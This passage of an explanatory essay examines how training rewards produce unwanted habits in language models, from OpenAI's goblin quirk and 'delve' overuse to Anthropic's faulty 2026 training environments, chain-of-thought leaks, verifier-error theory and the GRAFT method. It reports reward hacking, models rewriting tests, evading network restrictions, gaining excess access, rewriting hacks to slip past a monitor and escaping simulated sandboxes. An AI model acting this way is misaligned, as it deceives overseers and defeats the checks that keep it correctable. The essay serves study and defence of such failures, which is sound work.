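| Model | Penalty | Goblin mentions, training prompt | Goblin mentions, other prompts |
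|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty kept most mentions of goblins to the setting where the researchers had trained the model to make them, which suggests a developer can give one personality a quirk without giving it to all of them.

Without the penalty, a habit generally spread less when the training prompt put the model in an internal state further from its default one, based on 120 fine-tuned models and four habits. After training with a "Playful Mentor" prompt, which resembles Nerdy, the rate of goblin mentions was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. This suggests that a personality as distinctive as Nerdy should have contained the habit fairly well.

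Training in several stages may explain why the habit spread beyond the Nerdy prompt. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained it under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Recycled examples could have had a similar effect at OpenAI if some of them lacked the Nerdy prompt. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, so their results are only a rough guide to how a reward affects a much larger model.

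### The repairs and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses fell. OpenAI also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. Filtering by word needs some care, because most uses of "frog", for example, turned out to be legitimate.

These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. Retiring the Nerdy personality had removed the setting where most goblins appeared, but by then the fine-tuning data also contained goblin mentions.

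Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to the prompt, as it had done for GPT-4o before rolling that model back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction was visible in code OpenAI had posted on GitHub. It worked only where OpenAI inserted it, and the model-comparison company Arena, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, pointed out that its site ran GPT-5.5 without one.

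OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained from the start on filtered data and without the reward. Such a model would be the best test of both the diagnosis and the repair.

### What people noticed and what software found

People detected the problem every time. OpenAI says that the habit developed without the falling test score or jump in a training metric that usually reveals a bug. Users noticed a change in tone, and the safety researcher, following a hunch, narrowed it to two words that software could count. Months later, employees noticed the habit again in GPT-5.5.

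Software then did tasks too large for people, such as counting words across ChatGPT's traffic, comparing rollouts and searching the fine-tuning data. But the comparison of rollouts started with words that people had already picked out. Users had originally complained about overfamiliarity, and a check for that alone might have missed the goblins.

Human raters may also have helped cause the habit. Before OpenAI published its explanation, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters "must have been really into it", and Amanda Askell of Anthropic hoped that the labellers just loved goblins. OpenAI blamed the Nerdy reward but did not say how it produced the reward's scores. If they came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, a few labellers' tastes could still have caused the habit.

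### "Delve" and human feedback

Researchers outside the AI companies have studied an older verbal habit with much less information. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused and that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts. They found no evidence that the words came from the training data. They suspected human feedback, but an experiment with 201 participants in India was inconclusive. Participants tended to reject abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

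Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried again in two steps. They first had the Base and Instruct versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 complete 9,853 abstracts from 2020. Only Instruct had been trained on human preferences. It used "underscore" as a verb 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for Base, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. Earlier studies had called 32 words overused, and Instruct used 28 of them more often than Base did. However, Instruct had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback.

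In the second step, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer such words. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, then chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version rich in the words Instruct favoured and one with few of them. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire labellers, and kept 4,039 ratings after excluding careless or very fast participants. Participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

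Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but the evidence is weaker. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for the repeated ratings, but it tests whether the share differs from zero when it should test whether it differs from 50 per cent. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance would produce a lead this large about one time in eight.

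The experiment also left out "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed versions containing the best-known AI words to avoid a backlash. In pairs featuring "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, participants chose the version containing it only 46.6 per cent of the time.

Even if the preference is real, it is small. Under the Bradley–Terry model, winning 52.4 per cent of comparisons corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. At β = 0.1, that makes the wordier version about 2.6 times as likely, but Llama's use of "underscore" rose 29-fold. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is for whole abstracts and the second is for a single word. Still, it suggests that human preference would not explain the rise without harder optimisation, repeated rounds of training or some other cause.

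Models also overuse certain words in languages other than English. A follow-up by Juzek, *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026), found a verb meaning roughly "emphasise" among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, according to the summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026). This would be consistent with models learning a preference mainly from English feedback and carrying it into other languages. But *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies models' overuse of a rhetorical figure, describes the link between such habits and preference training as an inference.

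### One reward or many tastes

A named reward is easier to investigate than a taste shared by many labellers, because researchers can compare its scores for different answers and switch it off. A shared taste is spread across thousands of comparisons, none of which looks wrong by itself. Detecting a preference of 52.4 per cent reliably takes about 3,400 independent ratings, and that only shows that the preference exists. Finding the comparisons that produced it in the model would take something like the statistical methods that estimate the influence of individual training examples.

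But OpenAI had the rollouts, the scores and the fine-tuning data, while Juzek and Ward had to imitate a labelling process that companies keep secret. "Goblin" is also a rare word that is easy to count, and OpenAI could compare outputs with and without the Nerdy setting.

Open data can make up for some of this. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which five commercial models used 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. They had five reward models score both the original wording and a version reordered to "Y, not X". Three usually gave the original a higher score, even where the contrast was unnecessary. In the public preference data for two open models, the preferred answers were 15 and 27 per cent more likely to contain the phrase than the rejected ones. These results suggest preference training as a cause, but the phrase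 also became more common during supervised fine-tuning, and Peng and colleagues say that only controlled retraining could establish the cause.

Knowing which reward was added does not guarantee a firm diagnosis either. OpenAI knew it had added a thumbs reward to GPT-4o and had full access to its own training, but still offered only a tentative explanation. We therefore can't tell from the goblin and "delve" cases how much of the difference comes from having a single reward and how much from having the records. A fairer test would be for one developer with complete records to trace one habit to a style reward and another to its labellers' choices.

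## Faulty training tasks at Anthropic in 2026

Engineers can read the code that computes a verifiable reward, so a fault in a training environment should be easier to trace than a preference shared by many labellers. Anthropic's training problems in 2026 partly support this. Its engineers could fix a faulty environment directly, but the company was producing environments faster than it could check them, and one serious fault caused no obvious change in the model's behaviour.

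### How a pass or fail changes the weights

The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) credits DeepSeek's R1 model with making verifiable rewards prominent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training method, group relative policy optimisation. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, a program scores each one, and software compares each score with the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

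Here r is the reward for one attempt, the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group's rewards, and A is the attempt's advantage. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A cap on how much each update can change the probabilities keeps training stable.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

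These numbers depend only on the scores. If both passing attempts cheated, for example by rewriting the tests, training reinforces cheating as strongly as it would reinforce honest passes, and makes the six honest attempts less likely. If only one of the passing attempts cheated, both still get +1.73.

Training reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rarer. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question. If only one attempt passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 for each pass when half the attempts pass. This helps a model learn from a rare success on a hard problem, but it reinforces a rare cheat just as strongly.

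The worst case is a task that is impossible to solve honestly, perhaps because its tests contain a mistake. When all 16 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. If 1 per cent of attempts cheat successfully, about 15 per cent of groups will contain at least one successful cheat. Only those groups change the weights, so the task can only train the model to cheat.

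DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because it had found that reward models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them took a lot of computing power. In R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Its earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

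That was a reasonable view of maths problems, where the model puts its final answer in a box and a program compares it with the known result. An agent has far more to exploit, because it can edit files, run commands and sometimes reach the internet. Rising test scores also don't prove that a reward is sound. *Sailing by the Stars* cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can substitute for correct ones when training some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

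### Notes to an imagined reviewer

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two habits that appeared during the model's reinforcement learning that February. The company published this account on 31 August, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

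The first habit was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks that never mentioned one. As with OpenAI's goblins, a habit that training had encouraged in one setting spread to others.

The second habit was piling disclaimers and caveats onto answers, which kept raising the model's score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a caveat earns 1 point if it admits a real flaw in the answer and loses none if it doesn't. A caveat with only a 10 per cent chance of being relevant still adds 0.1 points on average, so the best strategy is to include every caveat the model can think of.

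Now suppose that a needless caveat costs 0.2 points. If p is the chance that a caveat is relevant, its expected reward is:

p − 0.2(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.2

This is positive only when p is above one in six, so the 10 per cent caveat is no longer worth adding. But scoring honesty probably requires a judge that can interpret language, and such a judge may not reliably tell a needless caveat from a useful one. A reward can run automatically inside a training environment and still be harder to check than a test suite.

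Anthropic undid three days of training by going back to a version of the model from before the habits appeared. It then changed the environments so that the model would not learn the habits again, and resumed training.

### What a rollback restores and what it costs

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Rolling back to a checkpoint discards everything the model has learned since, including useful skills from unrelated tasks. Anthropic therefore lost three days of progress and had to pay for the computing again.

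Instead of rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, developers can keep the current weights and train the habit away. This preserves the useful progress, but they can confirm only that it has removed the effects they know how to measure. A rollback also removes effects that nobody has noticed, if they began after the checkpoint.

Anthropic faced this choice again with two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's explanation in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had built a dataset of conversations in which the model misbehaves and then reports it. The model was supposed to imitate only the reporting, but a bug made it imitate the misbehaviour too.

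At that stage, the new model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to go along with harmful text that testers had inserted in the model's voice. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty dataset, "out of an abundance of caution". Mowshowitz objects to that phrase, arguing that developers should routinely rewind training whenever the cost is reasonable.

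How much training has to be undone depends mainly on how soon someone notices an unwanted habit. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that these habits have so far developed gradually during training, so developers who watch continuously can go back a few days instead of weeks. It warns that this may not last, and that a sudden change could come at the most dangerous time.

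A rollback changes only the weights, so the training environments also need fixing or the model may learn the habit again. It doesn't remove bad examples that have already entered other datasets, as happened with the goblins. A rollback also depends on having a good checkpoint. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o restored a version that was also sycophantic.

A rollback also lets developers test a diagnosis. They can resume training from the same checkpoint with only the suspect environments changed and see whether the habit returns. If it does, the cause lies at least partly elsewhere. Otherwise the diagnosis looks stronger, although the habit could also have failed to return by chance, because the model will not make exactly the same attempts again.

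### More environments than Anthropic could check

Anthropic had been building tools to detect unwanted behaviour in reinforcement learning since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it discovered only late in training that the model tended to hack rewards. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during training. A person still had to judge each environment the software flagged, and by the spring of 2026 new faults were appearing faster than staff could remove or fix them.

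Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes how the company tested a key part of its monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The monitor caught about 90 per cent of them often enough to rate them as severe problems. It was unreliable on hacks that looked more like ordinary work, such as completing only the part of a task that the scoring program would check, or stating a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

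The testers also had Mythos Preview rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. No hack fell below the threshold for a severe problem after a single rewrite. When the model could rewrite a hack up to 50 times and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because the company does not use the monitor's verdicts as a reward, so the model gets no such practice in evading them.

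Software also reviewed several hundred thousand attempts from Mythos Preview's training. Another Claude model wrote summaries and rated how worrying each one was, and researchers read summaries and related transcripts throughout training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that in about 0.05 per cent of attempts, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would give it a shortcut, and that it succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. In about 0.2 per cent, it gained more access to its environment than the task allowed, for example by recovering information deliberately hidden from it.

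These rates are low, but reinforcement learning involves many attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. In a run of that size, a success rate of 0.01 per cent would produce about 530 successful hacks. If most honest attempts at the same task failed, a group-relative update would also give each of those hacks a large advantage.

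In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It wrote a specification that every reward and environment now has to meet, and rebuilt its review process. The teams that had built the environments used the time to test and fix them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in production for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A flagged environment could return to training only after it had been fixed and recertified.

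More than 10 per cent is a high proportion for environments that were already in use. But some were flagged for other faults, and the model may not have exploited every opportunity to cheat, so the figure doesn't mean that 10 per cent of the training rewarded cheating.

The freeze did not permanently solve the problem, and after the July incidents Anthropic separately paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some were still on hold at the end of August, awaiting manual review or better monitoring.

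### When reviewers dismiss a correct flag

Human review can make an automated check less effective. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty. The software flags 90 of the faulty ones and 90 of the 900 sound ones, so half of the 180 flags that reviewers must judge are false alarms. If the reviewers wrongly dismiss one in five of the correct flags, they return 18 faulty environments to training, more than the 10 that the software missed.

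False alarms make these mistakes more likely, because a reviewer who has just dismissed several in a row and still has a long queue may not look closely at the next one. A faulty environment can also appear to work, since the honest solution passes its tests, but so would solutions that should fail.

As in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, human review helps only if people are more accurate than the software on the cases they judge. Developers could measure reviewers' accuracy by having a second person recheck a random sample of dismissed flags, or by mixing in environments with known faults.

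Anthropic is instead tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should keep out more of the faulty environments, but it will also delay more of the sound ones unless the flags become more accurate. The company expects that working more closely with the people who build the environments will help improve the flags' accuracy.

### The model's reasoning reached the reward code

Models such as Mythos Preview write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Anthropic tries to keep this text from affecting the reward, because a model that loses reward for writing "I will fake this result" may learn to stop writing it while still faking results. Investigators would then lose one of their best sources of evidence about why a model did something.

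In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that reward code had access to the model's reasoning in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected office tasks, tasks performed through a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and maths environments. The same error had occurred in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic traced the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs its environments, and found other problems in code that had become messy over time. The search did not end there. Its August risk report, as quoted by Mowshowitz, gave new estimates for several models:

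| Model | Episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Mowshowitz regards these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic said it had previously believed it had removed almost every source of the leak, but then found more.

Giving the scoring code access to a model's reasoning affects training only if the reward depends on that reasoning. A program that checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total gives the same score whatever the model wrote in its reasoning. But Anthropic says the code with access to the reasoning sometimes included preference models, which could well score an attempt lower if the model had written about cutting corners.

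The effect on Mythos Preview is uncertain. In SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, it succeeded in about 3.8 per cent of attempts with long reasoning, compared with almost zero for earlier models. In April Anthropic thought it plausible that the leak had contributed to such abilities. According to Mowshowitz, by August the company believed the leak had substantially reduced how much monitors could learn from the model's reasoning. However, Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the test result alone cannot show how much the leak contributed.

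### Redwood Research's criticism

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research responded to the April disclosure with *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It pointed out that this was at least the second independent accident of its kind. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this.

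Redwood Research argued that a simple audit, such as reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received, would probably have caught the larger leak. If 8 per cent of examples contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random examples include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. With the later estimate of 5.1 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 190.

Redwood also thought that a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the error in the earlier models. The August figures make this less convincing for Opus 4.6. If 0.2 per cent of examples were exposed, an audit of 100 would have had only an 18 per cent chance of including one. Checking one example from each environment would probably work better, because a misconfiguration is likely to affect most attempts in an environment.

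Redwood also suggested an automatic check, in which software changes only the reasoning in a finished attempt and calculates the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code must be using the reasoning. Redwood guessed that a reasonably reliable process for catching such environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build, although it called its reconstruction of events inside Anthropic wild speculation.

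It mainly warned that developers will need much more careful processes as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. It praised Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and accepted that they did not reflect the general quality of the company's safety work, because preserving readable reasoning had not been a top priority. It also doubted that the errors were the main reason Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. If that is right, fixing them will not fully restore the reasoning's value as evidence.

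A rollback was less useful here than in February. The model did nothing as obvious as writing notes to a reviewer, so nobody knew to roll it back, and the fault had affected several models by the time Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also trains new models partly on text written by earlier ones. Redwood warns that a new model could learn from those examples to leave things out of its reasoning, even if its own reward code has no access to that reasoning.

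### Finding the task behind a habit

Once engineers know which environment is at fault, they can often find the mistake in its code, correct it and rerun old attempts to check that cheats no longer pass. OpenAI could not do this with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used to train GPT-4o, because the problem came from users' liking for flattery rather than from a mistake in code. When Anthropic finds a reward hack, it therefore aims to patch the incorrect reward or the weakness in the environment, and it keeps its monitors out of the reward so that they remain an independent check.

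Finding the environment that caused a behaviour is harder. The notes to the reviewer appeared on tasks without faults, so inspecting only those tasks would not have revealed the cause. The word "reviewer" was a useful clue for Anthropic, as "goblin" was for OpenAI. Investigators have no such word to search for when the problem is a general willingness to take shortcuts, and many environments may each contribute a little to it.

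Training can produce bad behaviour even when no environment contains an obvious mistake. When Anthropic's staff began using early versions of Mythos Preview in February, the model occasionally took reckless actions to get around obstacles. The company had seen loosely similar hacks in training but had not known what they would lead to in real use. It concluded that some rewarded hacks might have contributed, but the behaviour was mainly an unintended generalisation from the training as a whole. It thought an important cause was that too few tasks covered such situations. Engineers cannot find a missing task by reading the code of existing ones, so Anthropic added environments that penalised this behaviour.

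Anthropic believes that training environments that reward cheating, or that cannot be solved without it, cause a disproportionate share of misaligned behaviour. It suspects that they contributed to the July incidents, and tested the idea by deliberately training a model on hackable tasks. But repairing every environment would not guarantee how a model behaves elsewhere. A commenter on *anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that a model that never cheats in training may be reliably honest, or may cheat only when it benefits from doing so, and that real work offers many such opportunities.

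## Experiments on repairing automated rewards

Anthropic spent the spring of 2026 finding and fixing faulty training environments. To see what a model learns from unfixed environments, Anthropic trained a model comparable to its Claude Opus releases on 80 real environments known to be hackable. Models had hacked some of these during real training runs, and reviewers had found weaknesses in others during quality checks.

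The researchers then placed the model in simulated situations, some based on that summer's cybersecurity incidents. Another language model made up the result of every command, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and attack other simulated computers. It would also tamper with its own reward, give dangerous advice if that would satisfy a grader, and keep trying to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

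Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before the extra training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The earlier version is the more useful comparison because only the extra training separates it from the final model. Some of the change could still come from more reinforcement learning of any kind. Training another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would test this.

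Anthropic chose these environments because they were faulty, so the result does not measure the effect of ordinary training. The experiment shows how concentrated cheating can affect a model, but not how much harm a few faulty tasks do when mixed with many sound ones.

Anthropic also found evidence that alignment training environments, which reward a model for behaving as its developers intend, can substantially reduce reward hacking. The choice of environments seems to matter. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), whose abstract Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, used chat-like prompts to safety-train a model that had learned to cheat. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

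### Correcting the scorer with trusted checks

Developers can prevent some cheating by checking a sample of the answers that the scoring program accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when this works. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the verifier is the program that accepts or rejects each answer. They define a hack as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, whether or not the model cheated deliberately. They also assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so:

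p = p_G + p_H and q = p_H / p

Here p is the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H is the probability of a hack. The hacked share, q, is the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. Training raises p, which includes both correct answers and hacks. If p rises from 60 to 80 per cent while q rises from 30 to 60 per cent, the average reward goes up by a third but correct answers fall from 42 to 32 per cent.

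The hacked share grows during training whenever:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moving the weights in the directions s_G, s_H and s_N makes correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The first term is positive if favouring correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct ones, and negative if it favours correct answers over hacks. The second term is never negative. It grows with q because hacks affect training more when they make up more of the accepted answers, so hacking can reinforce itself.

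In one of the paper's simulations, the first term started at −1 and the second at 4q. The outcome depended on how common hacks were at the start:

| Initial hacked share | Sum of the two terms at the start | Correct answers as the reward rose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | +1.0 | Fell throughout |

Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone cannot be used to detect hacks, even if it contains every answer, score and weight update. Two cases could have the same verifier, with every accepted answer correct in the first and half of them wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. Any alarm that detects the hacks in the second case will also go off in the first. Collecting more scores from the same verifier doesn't help.

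This proof applies only to monitors that know nothing about the task beyond the verifier's scores. A person or an AI model that understands the task may well recognise that deleting a test is cheating, but that knowledge has to come from outside the verifier.

An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. The training software uses the hacks that audits find to estimate which change to the weights would make hacks more likely, then subtracts that change from the normal update. If only a random quarter of accepted answers are audited, the software counts each hack found four times to make up for those in the unaudited answers.

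Subtracting this change can also make correct answers rarer, because the same weights produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Acceptance then keeps rising at the same rate, so any reduction in hacks produces an equal gain in correct answers. Their main theorem says that a strong enough correction makes hacks less likely and correct answers more likely at the same time. It also limits the hacked share at time t:

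q(t) ≤ q(0) · e^(−kt) + (D / 4k) · (1 − e^(−kt))

Here k is the strength of the correction and D is the greatest pressure towards hacks from the verifier's rewards. The effect of the initial hacked share fades, leaving a limit of D / 4k. With D = 0.4 and k = 1, that limit is 10 per cent, and doubling k halves it. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and accurate audits that cover every hack the model might produce.

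To test the correction under more realistic conditions, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace six digits with six pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last pair, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. It then went through 20 rounds of group-relative reinforcement learning, with 16 answers per round. The results are averages of five runs:

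| Training | Correct answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Adjusted correction, all accepted answers audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Adjusted correction, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Plain correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of only 72 audits per run. The plain correction, which leaves out the adjustment for acceptance, finished at least as well as the adjusted one. With full auditing, the adjustment mainly helped the model improve sooner. After five rounds, 85 per cent of answers were correct with the adjustment, compared with 66 per cent for the plain correction.

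So few audits were enough partly because hacks were common from the start. If only 0.01 per cent of accepted answers were hacks, 72 random audits would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding one, and reaching a 95 per cent chance would take about 30,000 audits. Developers could audit suspicious answers more often, but every accepted answer needs some chance of being selected for the estimate to remain unbiased.

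The audits in this experiment were also never wrong, because a program could work out the full answer. People auditing complex code may accept the same wrong answers as the verifier, as the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment often did. The correction would leave those errors in place. It also doesn't fix the verifier's wrongful rejections of correct answers, since the audits cover only accepted answers.

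### Confining what the model learns from cheating

Penalising the cheating that a monitor detects can leave undetected cheating in place. GRAFT, short for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning, also relies on a monitor but doesn't change the reward. The model still learns from flagged attempts, but GRAFT stores what the model learns from them in extra weights that developers later remove.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of choosing which parts of a network learn from which examples. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into GRAFT, a method for language models. GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small sets of new weights, the "retain" and "forget" adapters. In the main experiment, the adapters together add about 0.7 per cent to the model's size.

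At each training step, the model attempts tasks with both adapters switched on. The scoring program rewards the attempts, and the monitor flags any cheating it detects. Unflagged attempts update both adapters, while flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double the usual strength. The doubling makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Otherwise, the model would learn flagged behaviour more slowly, and the monitor would in effect be penalising that behaviour.

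Developers also train the model on "anchor" tasks, usually ones where it cannot cheat, with only the retain adapter switched on. This is the form of the model they will use once training ends and they delete the forget adapter.

GRAFT also changes how software calculates an attempt's advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of unflagged attempts) / standard deviation of all rewards

Suppose four of eight attempts cheat, and the monitor flags all four. Each flagged attempt scores 1, as does one of the four honest attempts, while the other three score 0. The average over all eight attempts is 0.625, which would give the honest success an advantage of +0.77 and each honest failure −1.29, so the retain adapter would learn mostly from failures. Using the average of the unflagged attempts, 0.25, gives the honest success +1.55 and each honest failure −0.52, so the advantages that train the retain adapter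 sum to zero.

### How well GRAFT worked

Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B, using a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and the code for testing it, and got full reward if the solution passed that test. It could cheat in three ways, only one of which the monitor could detect. The researchers had already shown the starting model examples of cheating so that the behaviour would be more consistent across runs.

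| Method | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged attempts | about 26% |
| Two adapters, all attempts updating both, one then deleted | about 22% |
| GRAFT, before deleting the forget adapter | up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting it | 1.6% |

With no intervention, the model cheated on most attempts. The 22 per cent result shows that deleting an adapter alone is not enough, and that GRAFT depends on sending flagged attempts to the forget adapter. GRAFT also improved the model's honest performance, raising its solve rate by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's text, though one of the paper's tables implies 19.

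The researchers also compared GRAFT with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable and later remove that instruction. GRAFT did better when every task allowed cheating. When only half of them did, inoculation prompting matched it on both cheating and honest performance, without training extra weights. GRAFT's advantage may therefore be smaller when training includes many tasks that do not allow cheating.

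It is less clear why GRAFT also prevents cheating that the monitor misses. In the number game, the model could already earn full reward by cheating in the way the monitor recognised, so finding another way would have added little reward. Ward and colleagues suggest two further explanations, though they describe the evidence for both as limited. The forget adapter may make all cheating more likely, so training changes the retain adapter less when an undetected cheat succeeds. Alternatively, the forget adapter may already contain features useful for cheating, and so take up most of what the model learns from undetected cheats.

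GRAFT fails if learning from detected cheating doesn't carry over to other forms. In six simpler environments with a model of only 135 million weights, it reduced cheating more than penalties or filtering did. But when the researchers swapped which forms of cheating the monitor could recognise in an addition task, the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60 per cent of the time. GRAFT also often led to worse performance on the intended task than a penalty did. Without anchor tasks, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six environments, but there was no significant difference in the number game.

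Ward and colleagues then adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning and trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the attempts cheated, but only a fifth of those were labelled as cheating. When the researchers told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated about 30 per cent of the time. However, it is not always desirable for a model to ignore an instruction. Without that instruction, most methods kept cheating below about 5 per cent. Each method had only one training run.

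The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots, and the largest model had 8 billion weights. Each attempt was a single response, unlike the long agent tasks used at Anthropic. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments where penalties fail, so their results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. An AI monitor might also make less predictable mistakes than these rules.

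GRAFT may handle rare cheating better than audits because its monitor can read every attempt, but the monitor has to recognise at least one form of the cheating. Audits can catch errors that nobody anticipated, provided they are common enough to appear in the sample. Neither method can fix a task that is impossible to solve without cheating, so engineers still have to repair or remove it.

### Has the model improved, or learned to please its grader?

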